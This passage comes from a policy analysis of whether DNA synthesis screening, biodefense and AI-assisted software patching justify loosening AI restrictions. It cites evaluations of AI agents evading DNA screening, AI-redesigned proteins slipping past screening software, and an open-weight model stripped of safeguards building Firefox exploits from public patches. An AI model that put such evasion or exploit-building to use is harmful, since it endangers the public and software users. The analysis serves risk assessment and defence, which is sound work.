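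Estimates of this kind exist for biology, but they show how easy it is to ask the wrong question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if, in addition, both AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders.

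Those measures would remove 68 percent of the total risk, or 89 percent of the risk that AI added. An analyst who compared a belief about one of these percentages with a measurement of the other could mistake an accurate belief for an error. The measures also combine a form of hardening (screening) with model safeguards and a restriction (keeping weights private), so the experts' answers don't show how much they trusted screening alone.

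#### Correct the belief

An analyst could ask officials or their staff how strict a rule should be, tell a random half of them how much protection the defenses have been measured to provide and the other half an unrelated fact, and then ask again. The answers need a scale, such as the number of months a company must wait before a public release.

Suppose officials believed that defenses gave 80 percent protection, learned that the true figure was 50 percent, and raised their preferred stringency from 0.57 to 0.96. Their mistaken belief would explain all of the excess loosening. If they raised it only to 0.70, either something else also made them want a loose rule or they didn't believe the new figure. Asking them to estimate protection again would help show which.

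Officials who judged the defense correctly will not change their position, whether or not they serve an industry. To identify those who do, the analyst has to compare the rule each official prefers with the rule that official's own estimates would justify if everyone's harm and burden were counted.

#### Check the timing

A company may announce a defense months before anyone uses it, so a government that loosens a rule on the day of the announcement does so before the defense protects anyone. That could be sensible if deployment is certain and new rules take a long time to pass, or if the looser rule takes effect only once the defense is in place. Waiting for deployment doesn't prove good judgment, because officials can still overrate a defense that is in use.

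#### Compare several defenses

Medicine again provides a precedent. *Behavioral Health Economics* (Schwartzstein, 2019) reports how patients in a large American experiment responded to paying part of the cost of their care. They cut their use of both beta blockers, which protect the heart, and cold remedies by 40 percent. They cut their use of insulin by 44 percent but of hay fever treatment by only 6 percent. People who knew the value of each treatment would probably have given up the less important ones first.

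If the rules are otherwise similar, a government that responds to actual protection should loosen more where protection is greater, though not necessarily in proportion. In the illustrative model, an increase in protection from 0 to 50 percent justifies lowering stringency by 0.37, and the smaller increase from 50 to 80 percent justifies lowering it by another 0.39. This pattern doesn't rule out excessive compensation, because a government that overrated every defense to the same degree would also loosen more for better ones.

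#### Check the scope

People can respond sensibly to one protection and still draw false conclusions about another. In rural Malawi, researchers told a random selection of about 1,200 men that circumcision reduces the transmission of HIV. *Responding to risk*, by Godlonton, Munthali and Thornton, found no evidence that this led circumcised men to have riskier sex. Uncircumcised men became more careful after hearing it, according to J-PAL's *Responding to Risk* (2015), a briefing from a research center that runs randomized trials of social programs. The protection was real, since the briefing also reports that three medical trials had found circumcision up to 60 percent effective.

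But J-PAL's *Circumcision, Information, and HIV Prevention in Malawi* reports that the men who received the information were also more likely to believe, incorrectly, that circumcision lowers a woman's risk of infection. Their wives held similar beliefs, although the researchers had provided no information about women's risk. Viscusi found a comparable spillover in behavior, in which parents became careless with medicines that had no safety cap.

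For AI, the analyst would list the dangers that a defense reduces and check whether officials also loosened rules about other dangers. If hospitals patch their software and a government then relaxes its rules on AI biology tools, the patches don't justify the change. The test is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because publishing its weights gives people access to both its biology and its hacking capabilities. A government might accept somewhat more biological risk in exchange for large benefits elsewhere, without believing that software patches reduce that risk.

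#### Watch what happens after a failure

This test is the weakest because officials would tighten the rule after a defense fails whether or not they had overestimated it. Suppose that protection in the illustrative model falls from 50 to 20 percent and everyone finds out. Officials who had judged protection correctly would tighten the rule from 0.96 to 1.20, while those who had believed it was 80 percent would tighten it from 0.57 to 1.20. The analyst therefore has to look at how much officials tighten the rule and whether the failure was large enough to explain the change.

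Failure to tighten restrictions is also ambiguous. Officials may still trust the defense, they may not want to upset an industry, or the model's weights may already be public, which no new rule can undo.

### Measuring actual protection

Most of these tests need an estimate of actual protection. A simple starting point is

actual protection = coverage × effectiveness × persistence

*Coverage* is the share of expected harm that would come through targets or routes where the defense is in use. *Effectiveness* is the share of that harm the defense prevents before attackers adapt to it. *Persistence* is the fraction of this effect that remains after they adapt. Actual protection is the product of the three, so 80 percent coverage, 90 percent effectiveness and 50 percent persistence give 36 percent protection. A company that advertised only the 90 percent would be very misleading about protection,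 even though the figure is accurate for effectiveness.

An analyst has to weight coverage by harm. If 90 percent of hospitals install a patch but half of the expected damage would occur at the remaining 10 percent, coverage is 50 percent. Inspections and installation records can provide the raw numbers.

Measuring a defense's effectiveness requires trials in realistic conditions, such as having testers attack a patched network. To estimate how long that effectiveness will persist, the testers should learn how the defense works, try to get around it, and try again later with newer AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites evaluations in which AI agents completed multistep laboratory tasks that included evading DNA screening. A test result from a year ago may therefore overstate current protection.

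Often nobody has done the testing an analyst would need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many safeguards for specialized biology tools have not been thoroughly tested. Those are model safeguards, not hardening, but an analyst who wants to know how much access they still block also lacks thorough test results for many of them.

#### When multiplication misleads

Attackers don't choose their routes at random. Suppose nine of ten suppliers screen their orders perfectly and all ten are equally easy to find. An attacker who tries one supplier at random fails 90 percent of the time, while one who tries all ten always succeeds. If half the attackers behave in each way, protection is 45 percent. To get that figure from 90 percent coverage and 100 percent effectiveness, the analyst must also set persistence at 50 percent, which requires knowing how attackers search.

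Averages can hide differences between targets. Suppose half the expected harm would fall on large hospitals, where coverage and effectiveness are both 90 percent, and half on small ones, where both are 10 percent. Average coverage and average effectiveness are then both 50 percent. Leaving adaptation aside, multiplying these averages gives 25 percent protection, but the true figure is 41 percent because the defense is most common where it works best. Calculating protection for each group before averaging avoids the error.

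Two defenses that each stop half of all attacks will together stop 75 percent if their failures are unrelated, but only 50 percent if both fail against the same skilled attackers. An AI agent that helps with several steps of an attack could defeat several defenses at once, so assuming that their failures are unrelated may be too optimistic.

The formula can also underestimate protection. When most computers have a patch, a worm may run out of machines to infect, which protects even those without the patch. For a defense that attackers can overwhelm, like the emergency team in the earlier example, the analyst has to use the number of attacks expected under the looser rule.

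### What remains uncertain

Different values can lead to the same restrictions as mistaken beliefs. In the illustrative model, a company that ignored most of the harm chose the same stringency as overconfident officials. People may also honestly disagree about how much risk is worth accepting to give users more freedom.

A survey can measure people's values separately from their beliefs about the facts by giving everyone the same facts. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* had people choose between two proposed regulations shown side by side. Researchers could adapt that experiment to state how much harm would remain under each rule and how much the rule would burden honest users, and vary both figures. If people accept those figures, their choices would indicate how they weigh harm against burden.

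Trust in AI companies is harder to classify. A study of defenses should measure it separately from perceived risk, as *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* did. Some people who trust a company may believe its claims about a defense, while others may think the government should leave the company alone. Correcting those claims should change the first group's preferred rule but not the second's.

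Catastrophes are too rare for counting them to be useful. The experts estimated the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25 percent without the protective measures and 0.4 percent with them. The chance of ten years without an epidemic would be 88 percent at the higher risk and 96 percent at the lower. A quiet decade would therefore hardly help an analyst tell which risk applied, even though one is about three times the other.

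*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts computer security, where experts have decades of records of flaws and breaches, with biosecurity, where they have to reason mostly about attacks that have never happened. A biosecurity analyst can still test individual steps, such as whether a supplier stops a suspicious order, but has to rely on judgment to estimate how much those results change the risk of an epidemic.

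Estimates of outbreak risk vary widely. In the forecasting survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate predictions about the novices; their median prediction for novices using AI was 40 percent. After the forecasters saw the trial results and each other's answers, their estimates of outbreak risk moved closer together, but that doesn't show the new estimates were right.

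When experts disagree about how much protection defenses provide, the analyst should also report a range for how much of the loosening was mistaken. Suppose the evidence is consistent with anything from 30 to 70 percent protection, and officials who believed the figure was 80 percent lowered stringency from 1.33 to 0.57. Their mistaken belief accounts for 0.16 of that 0.76 reduction if protection is really 70 percent, and 0.56 if it is 30 percent. In either case, they loosened the rule too much. If they had believed the figure was 60 percent, they might have loosened it too much or too little, and the analyst could not tell which without better measurements.

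## Biodefense: protection that is slow to build and hard to observe

The tests in the last section are hard to apply to biology. Nobody can count the pandemics that a defense prevented, some of the most informative studies of DNA suppliers are secret, and most defenses take years to build. Keeping restrictions too long also burdens the people who develop vaccines and treatments.

### The restrictions at stake

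Companies that make general models decide who may get detailed help with laboratory biology, as Anthropic does through its access program. Other restrictions apply to biological design tools, AI systems trained on biological data to design proteins or whole genomes. Researchers have used one such tool, Evo 2, to design working viruses that infect bacteria, some of which differed enough from known viruses to count as new species. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) notes recent calls for tiered access to the most capable design tools, based on who the user is. Developers can also withhold a model's weights.

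Limits on general models probably matter most for novices, who need help with basic laboratory work. Limits on design tools matter more for skilled people who might make something new. Withholding model weights affects both groups. A defense might justify loosening one of these restrictions but not the others.

### What screening software catches

DNA suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) calls synthetic DNA the best place to intervene, because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it. The report considered more than 200 alternatives, from pipettes to safety cabinets. It was written by employees of Sentinel Bio, who have a stake in this conclusion because the nonprofit funds screening projects.

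The software does well in tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent developers a set of sequences without revealing which were dangerous. According to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool caught more than 95 percent of the dangerous ones and correctly classified more than 97 percent of all sequences.

Those were ordinary sequences, but Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and found that existing screening software could not reliably detect the new versions. They worked with four DNA companies to update the software. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that the updated tools caught an average of 97 percent of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work.

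Much of the same team set a harder test in July 2026, using sequences as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). Two of four updated tools did well without further changes (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. So developers can strengthen this defense fairly quickly, at least once someone has shown them the weakness.

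### What suppliers do with it

Screening software protects nobody if suppliers don't use it or ignore what it finds. Good software catches more than 95 percent of dangerous sequences, but Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped material they should have withheld. Those 36 included 12 of the 13 tested suppliers that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen.

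The two figures measure different things, and 5 percent probably underestimates how well suppliers would do in general. The test used one kind of order, and the IFP paper says that people have hotly debated its methods. But the paper also says that three unpublished studies, one of which its authors worked on, support the overall conclusion that screening is inadequate.

Screening coverage is also uncertain. According to Zakaria and colleagues, an outsider can identify screening at only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, or about 10 percent. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports an expert estimate that only 20 percent of orders go unscreened. Both figures could be right if large suppliers screen and many small ones don't, and some suppliers may screen without advertising it. An analyst needs to know the share of *dangerous* orders that would go to a supplier that screens, which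 neither figure measures.

### When the buyer chooses the supplier

In the last section's hypothetical example, nine of ten suppliers screened perfectly. Suppose, more realistically, that those nine catch 97 percent of dangerous orders. Screening would then stop a buyer who picks one supplier at random about 87 percent of the time (0.90 × 0.97). A buyer who finds the tenth supplier would still face almost no barrier.

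Many buyers would fall somewhere between these two. Suppose a buyer can't tell who screens and keeps trying after each refusal, but half of all refusals lead to an arrest. If q is the chance that a supplier stops an order, the chance that the buyer is arrested before getting the material is

0.5q ÷ (1 − 0.5q)

With q at 87 percent, that comes to 77 percent. The table gives the share of buyers that screening would stop at other levels of coverage.

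| Suppliers that screen | Buyer tries once at random | Buyer keeps trying and risks arrest | Buyer knows who doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 49% | 32% | 0% |
| 80% | 78% | 63% | 0% |
| 90% | 87% | 77% | 0% |
| 100% | 97% | 94% | No such supplier |

For the persistent buyer, raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent adds only about 6 percentage points of protection, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent adds 14. A more detailed model in the IFP paper shows a similar pattern. Patchy screening achieved almost nothing, and the benefit grew quickly once more than 50 to 60 percent of suppliers screened. The paper calls for more than 80 percent to do so by 2030.

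They also reject the common view that one careless supplier makes everyone else's screening useless. Their example is LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Fewer than 2 percent of cars had one in the cities that introduced it, but car theft there fell sharply because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid. The comparison slightly overstates how well DNA screening would deter attackers. A professional thief steals many cars, so even a small risk per theft adds up, whereas someone planning an attack may need only a few successful orders.

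Still, the LoJack example explains why protection is hard to observe. The IFP paper opposes public lists of suppliers that screen, because an attacker could use them to find suppliers that don't. The unpublished studies remain private partly for the same reason. This secrecy makes screening more effective, but it prevents outside analysts from checking whether officials have overrated screening. A government could publish the share of test orders that suppliers stopped, without naming the suppliers.

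Officials who take the 87 percent figure as the level of protection could loosen AI restrictions far too much. If half of dangerous buyers know which sellers won't stop them, actual protection is only about 44 percent. In the illustrative model from earlier, that would justify lowering the stringency of an AI restriction from 1.33 to 1.02, which would reduce harm from 26.5 to about 20 units. Officials who believed protection was 87 percent would lower stringency to 0.42, and harm would rise to about 37 units.

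### Seventeen years from guidance to enforcement

The US government first issued guidance on DNA screening in 2010, and it was voluntary even for researchers with federal grants. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* cites a 2015 report that found most companies were following it anyway. Treating their compliance as proof of protection would have been too optimistic, judging by the later tests, because a company can follow the guidance and still ship something dangerous.

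A 2024 framework called for nucleic acid suppliers to vouch for their own screening. Writing from inside the industry in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack says that companies that screen accept extra work, delays and lost sales, and that competitors who don't screen may win the orders. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* adds that there was no agreed way to verify that a supplier's screening worked.

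On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified. They must also report flagged orders and undergo testing by NIST. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

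The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 17 years after the first guidance. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers, though two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to them. A later president could revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding it may not get. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on the policy (王, 2026), the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening but warns that NIST has a lot to do in a short time.

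Other countries are moving at different speeds. As of June 2026, the European Union had proposed binding rules, New Zealand had a bill, and the United Kingdom had voluntary guidance. American rules may also have some effect abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers will adopt screening to keep their American customers. One German supplier that IFP spoke to had already bought better screening software for this reason.

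### Defenses for after an attack begins

Screening is meant to prevent an attack. The other main defenses limit the damage once people are getting sick, and they also work against natural outbreaks.

*Pathogen surveillance* means looking for signs of an outbreak, for example by testing sewage or sequencing samples from hospital patients. It can't prevent the first infections, but it gives everyone else more time. If cases double every five days and surveillance detects the outbreak 15 days sooner, the response can begin with an eighth as many cases. But a warning helps little without the equipment or vaccines to act on it.

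Protective equipment and clean air reduce the amount of virus people breathe in, but the benefit may not be proportional to the reduction. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others. If respirators and air filters cut transmission in half, each would infect 1.25 others, and the outbreak would keep growing. If they cut it by 70 percent, each would infect 0.75 others, and the outbreak would die out. An analyst who estimated protection from the equipment's performance alone could miss this threshold. Governments can stockpile respirators in advance, but air filters must be installed building by building.

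Even if researchers design a vaccine quickly, they still have to test it, and manufacturers have to produce enough for billions of people. IFP notes that the Covid-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. It expects new vaccines and treatments to take years even if AI speeds up the research. Toner recommends working on vaccines and drugs that protect against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine, and building factories that can expand production quickly.

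None of these defenses was close to complete in 2026. IFP wrote in June that the response to a biological attack in the near future would look much like the response to Covid-19, with lockdowns while people waited for vaccines. In July, *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) still listed pathogen surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment among the things governments might need to set up. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called in November for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

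Leicht and Phillips-Robins contrast this with software, where a few weeks of early access to Mythos might have been enough for companies to fix their most important flaws. They argue that the United States can't wait for a dangerous biology model to appear before building its biological defenses, because the work takes too long.

Commey's head-start formula, introduced earlier, gives a rough comparison of software and biological defense. Suppose attackers find a substitute for a restricted AI at Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 a year. Software defenders who need a month on average would have a 93 percent chance of finishing before attackers find a substitute during a one-year restriction. Biological defenders who need five years on average would have a 12 percent chance, and an unlimited restriction would raise that only to 17 percent.

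This supports Leicht and Phillips-Robins' advice to start early, but it also weakens the argument for restrictions, because a one-year adaptation buffer is not much use for a five-year project unless the project is already well under way. Restrictions may still be worthwhile for the attacks they prevent in the meantime.

### Evidence about the threat

Some of the best evidence on AI and biology is about how much AI helps attackers, not how well society can defend itself. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the laboratory trial that the forecasters in the last section tried to predict. AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the trial's 153 novices completed the core tasks.

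The trial was large for a laboratory study but too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. The completion rates given earlier amount to about four people with AI and five without it. If five succeeded without AI, roughly 13 or 14 would have had to succeed with it for the difference to be significant on a standard test. AI could therefore have doubled the success rate without the trial reliably detecting it. The IFP piece, written by employees of one of the study's funders, adds that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Its writers would bet that this is the last null result of its kind, because models have improved a lot since the trial.

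Even a precise null result would not show that society had become harder to attack. In the illustrative model, harm without any restriction is 100(1 − h), and hardening raises h. The trial provides evidence about the 100, which is the harm the AI would cause if there were no defenses.

A better defense and evidence that a model is less dangerous than expected can both justify a looser rule. If officials learn that a model is half as dangerous as they thought, the harm figure falls from 100 to 50, and the best stringency falls from 1.33 to 0.96. A defense that removed half the harm would have the same effect. But suppose a better model then comes out that is as dangerous as officials had originally feared. The best stringency stays at 0.96 if they loosened the rule because of a defense that still works, but returns to 1.33 if they loosened it because the old model was weak.

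A null result is therefore a reason to relax limits on the models in the trial, and perhaps on others that are no more capable, but a poor reason to relax a rule that also covers later models. Officials can also infer little from it about experts, who might use AI very differently from novices.

The same caution applies to two other reassuring facts. According to IFP, a few harmless proteins that AI had redesigned in a similar way to the dangerous ones did not reliably work when researchers made them, and there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. These facts suggest that the danger has been limited so far, but they don't show how many dangerous orders suppliers would stop.

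### Announcements and working defenses

The November policy illustrates the timing test. A government that loosened its AI rules in November 2026 because of the policy would have acted about 11 months before the policy took full effect, and before anyone knew whether NIST would have enough money. That might be reasonable if the looser rules also took effect in October 2027 and depended on the results of NIST's tests. Otherwise, it would suggest that officials had relied on the policy as protection when it had only been announced.

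When officials cite a budget for vaccine research, an analyst should ask how many doses factories could produce in the first few months of an outbreak. For disease surveillance, the analyst could ask how many places send in samples and how long the results take. Respirators in a warehouse are deployed in one sense, but they protect nobody until people receive and wear them.

### Known and novel agents

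*Beyond sequence similarity* describes current screening systems as limited tests that can rule out known dangerous sequences and close variants. They are less dependable for sequences that resemble nothing in the database. Researchers are developing software that predicts what a sequence would do, but in July 2026 Wittmann and colleagues wrote that none of it was ready for use. They also judged that current AI tools mostly could not design working proteins different enough to require such software.

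DNA screening can justify loosening some AI rules more than others. If a chatbot mainly helps a novice reproduce a known virus, good screening removes part of the danger, because the novice still has to get the material. The particular danger of a design tool is that it could produce something new, which screening is least able to catch. A government that relaxed limits on design tools because suppliers had become good at recognizing known viruses would fail the scope test.

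Vaccines have a similar limitation, since a stockpiled vaccine usually protects against one disease or a few related ones. Respirators and air filters don't depend on identifying the pathogen, so they would help against a new one as long as it spreads through the air. Once enough people have them, they are therefore a better reason than screening to loosen rules on design tools.

Screening also covers only one route to a dangerous pathogen. Gronvall worries that the November policy concentrates on synthetic DNA and leaves other routes open, and the IFP paper also calls for controls on live pathogens and commercial laboratories. The 87 percent in the hypothetical example is a share of dangerous orders, so the share of all biological harm that screening prevents would be lower.

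### How much loosening the defenses justify

There is a reasonable case for loosening some rules now. Screening software has improved, many large suppliers use it, and the United States will soon test those suppliers. If these measures provide even 30 percent protection, the best stringency in the illustrative model falls from 1.33 to 1.13. Looser rules would also help people developing vaccines and better screening.

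Verified researchers are the best place to start loosening restrictions. IFP proposes a credential that would let researchers prove their identity once and use it with both DNA suppliers and AI companies. It cites a study in which AI cut the price of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18. Cheap checks would make it easier to give biologists full access while refusing anonymous users. They might also justify stricter rules for anonymous users, because fewer honest people would be subject to those rules.

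The case against loosening AI restrictions further is stronger. The defenses that are slow to build are not in place, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins doubt that a country could ever build perfect resilience to pathogens. The IFP paper presents screening as a way to buy time for vaccines and protective equipment. If screening and AI restrictions are both temporary measures, progress on screening is a weak reason to abandon AI restrictions before the permanent defenses exist.

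Screening may also get worse. In November 2026, the day after the new policy came out, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) warned in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents could make many current screening methods inadequate unless developers update them. They work at Sentinel Bio and have promoted screening for years, yet they say it might become less robust than they had hoped, and that they would give it lower priority if it did. Officials should take this seriously, because advocates have little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of a defense they promote.

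Loosening too soon is most dangerous with open weights. If screening turns out to be weak, a government can withdraw the extra access it gave verified researchers but not weights that have been published, and a vaccine program started then might need years to catch up. Publishing the weights of a model no more capable than those in Hong and colleagues' trial is easier to defend, although someone could later find a way to make the model more useful to an attacker. For more capable models, the results of NIST's first tests of suppliers would be much better evidence than the policy that ordered the tests.

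## Software patching: flaws found, flaws fixed and fixes installed

Looser AI rules should be easier to justify for software than for biology. A vaccine program takes years, but a programmer can often fix a software flaw in days, and analysts can check much of this work in public records.

Those records mostly count flaws that someone has found, but finding a flaw doesn't by itself protect anyone. Someone also has to confirm the flaw, report it to the software's maintainers, and write a patch. Users then have to install the patch, and until they do, attackers can still get in. Publishing a patch can even increase the risk for a while, because it shows attackers where the flaw is.

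### A head start for selected defenders

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to help find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed before attackers had equally good AI. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other organizations to use on their own software and on open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The model can read a program's code, guess where it might fail, test the guess and write an *exploit*, which is code that uses a flaw to attack. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries.

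After one month, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company wrote that flaws were being found faster than people could verify, report and patch them. It also said that it would release models like Mythos to everyone once it had much stronger safeguards. Glasswing gave defenders time to harden their software, but Anthropic did not list that hardening as a condition for the release.

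### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Outsiders can closely follow only the part of the project in which Anthropic itself scans open-source software. The table combines the May counts in eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* with the November counts from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
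| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

The share of reports that had led to a patch rose from 6 to 12 percent. But the number of reports without a patch also rose, from 1,499 to 4,458, because Anthropic sent reports much faster than maintainers wrote patches.

By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 high- and critical-severity flaws, or 14 percent. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure. Finders normally allow 90 days for a fix, and most of that time had not yet passed. Some maintainers patch a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

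The 90-day period has since ended for everything Anthropic had reported by May. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by then, about 60 percent of those reports would still have no known patch more than five months later. Some of the missing patches might simply be unannounced, but overloaded maintainers are probably a large part of the reason.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, about 0.6 percent, and calls this a "staggering failure". Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares these figures with Anthropic's. The 217 are the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard counts all 629 findings for which maintainers have released a patch.

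The two counts also show different trends. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between early September and early November. But in September it had noted that the dashboard showed 421 patches, so by that count maintainers added 208 in about two months.

Dividing by 37,966 gives a poor picture of how maintainers are coping, because Anthropic had not yet told them about most of those findings. The 12 percent figure is better for that purpose. The larger denominator is still useful to someone who asks how much of what the AI found has led to a fix. With 629 patches, the answer is 1.7 percent, though many of the unreviewed findings may turn out to be wrong. (Both critics have an interest in the subject. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, as Cornelißen points out, and Cornelißen runs a smaller project that looks for flaws with AI.)

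The quality of flaw reports matters as well as their number. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of public records on AI and software flaws, report that maintainers had fixed 25 percent of the flaws that an outside firm checked first, but only 5 percent of those that Anthropic sent them directly. Some direct reports are wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe a vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Some reports therefore go unpatched because there is no flaw to fix, but every false report still takes up time that a maintainer could spend on a real one.

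Low fix rates also predate these AI models. Lbath and colleagues found that developers fixed only 26 percent of reports from syzbot, an automated tester for the Linux operating system, within 90 days. Developers fixed 82 of 87 reports from Google's Big Sleep, an AI system whose reports Lbath and colleagues class as curated. The two systems examine different software, so the way they send reports may not explain the whole difference.

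### What happened at companies with access

Glasswing partners also fix flaws in their own products, and those fixes do not appear in Anthropic's ledger. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that 180 of the 271 were high-severity. Mozilla wrote the code, employs people to fix it and decides when to release the next version, whereas a volunteer who receives a stranger's report may have none of these advantages.

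Mosk measured Glasswing's effect on large companies by comparing 13 participants with 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic's rules barred from its models. Mosk assumed that both groups' disclosures (public announcements of flaws in their products) would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing, and so attributed any extra growth among the participants to the project.

Between October 2025 and September 2026, disclosures by the Glasswing companies rose by about 120 percent relative to those by the Chinese companies, or roughly 36 more flaws per company each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Mosk found no effect when repeating the analysis with an imaginary launch one year earlier, which makes it less likely that the two groups' disclosure rates were already diverging.

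The increase was only about 40 percent when measured against 26 large companies from outside China. That comparison covers just the first two months, through May, because some of those companies may have joined Glasswing in June. The increase relative to Chinese companies was also smaller at first, at about 27 percent in the first month of access and 68 percent in the second. The two comparisons therefore agree better than the figures of 120 and 40 percent suggest.

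The extra disclosures don't seem to have slowed repairs. Mosk looked at flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to companies, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. But these data include only flaws that companies had already fixed and announced. Most of the 10,000 serious flaws that partners had found by May were still secret, and some could have been waiting in a long queue to be fixed.

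Companies without access also got some of the benefit. Outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in software from other non-Chinese companies. They apparently moved to software where they faced less competition from AI.

Protection depends on whether attackers do less harm, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Relative to Chinese companies, the share of the Glasswing companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds from 1.4 percent. But the *number* of exploited flaws did not change relative to the large non-Chinese companies. Suppose a company discloses 100 flaws and attackers exploit two. If it later discloses 220 and attackers still exploit two, the share falls from 2 to 0.9 percent, but customers suffer as many attacks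 as before.

Mosk gives the same explanation for the fall and does not treat it as proof that Glasswing prevented attacks. The counts can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. Any benefit may also arrive late, because attackers had prepared most of the secret exploits they used in mid-2026 before Glasswing began. Mosk also could not observe whether anyone installed the patches.

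### When a patch helps the attacker

The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it. During this time, an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out how to exploit the original flaw.

Turning a patch into a working exploit used to require rare expertise. In a June 2026 study, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built 8 working exploits from them without human help. It also built 8 exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. These exploits let a user with few privileges take full control of the computer.

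Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organization, found in October 2026 that attackers no longer need a restricted model. Its researchers used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. They gave it a released version of Firefox and the public code changes made since that release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that each exploit took 12 to 48 hours. Visiting a malicious web page would have exposed the files on a victim's computer.

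Updating promptly would not have protected these users, because the fixes were already visible in Firefox's public code but Mozilla had not yet sent them out in an update. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late. This secrecy helps less if an AI can learn enough from the changed code to exploit the flaws.

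The attack relied partly on published fixes, but GLM 5.3 also had to find an undisclosed flaw to escape Firefox's sandbox, which separates a web page from the rest of the computer. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159.0 on October 27, after the researchers reported it, so an attacker would now need another way out of the sandbox. The researchers spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome and failed. Chrome may be better protected, although a stronger model might still succeed.

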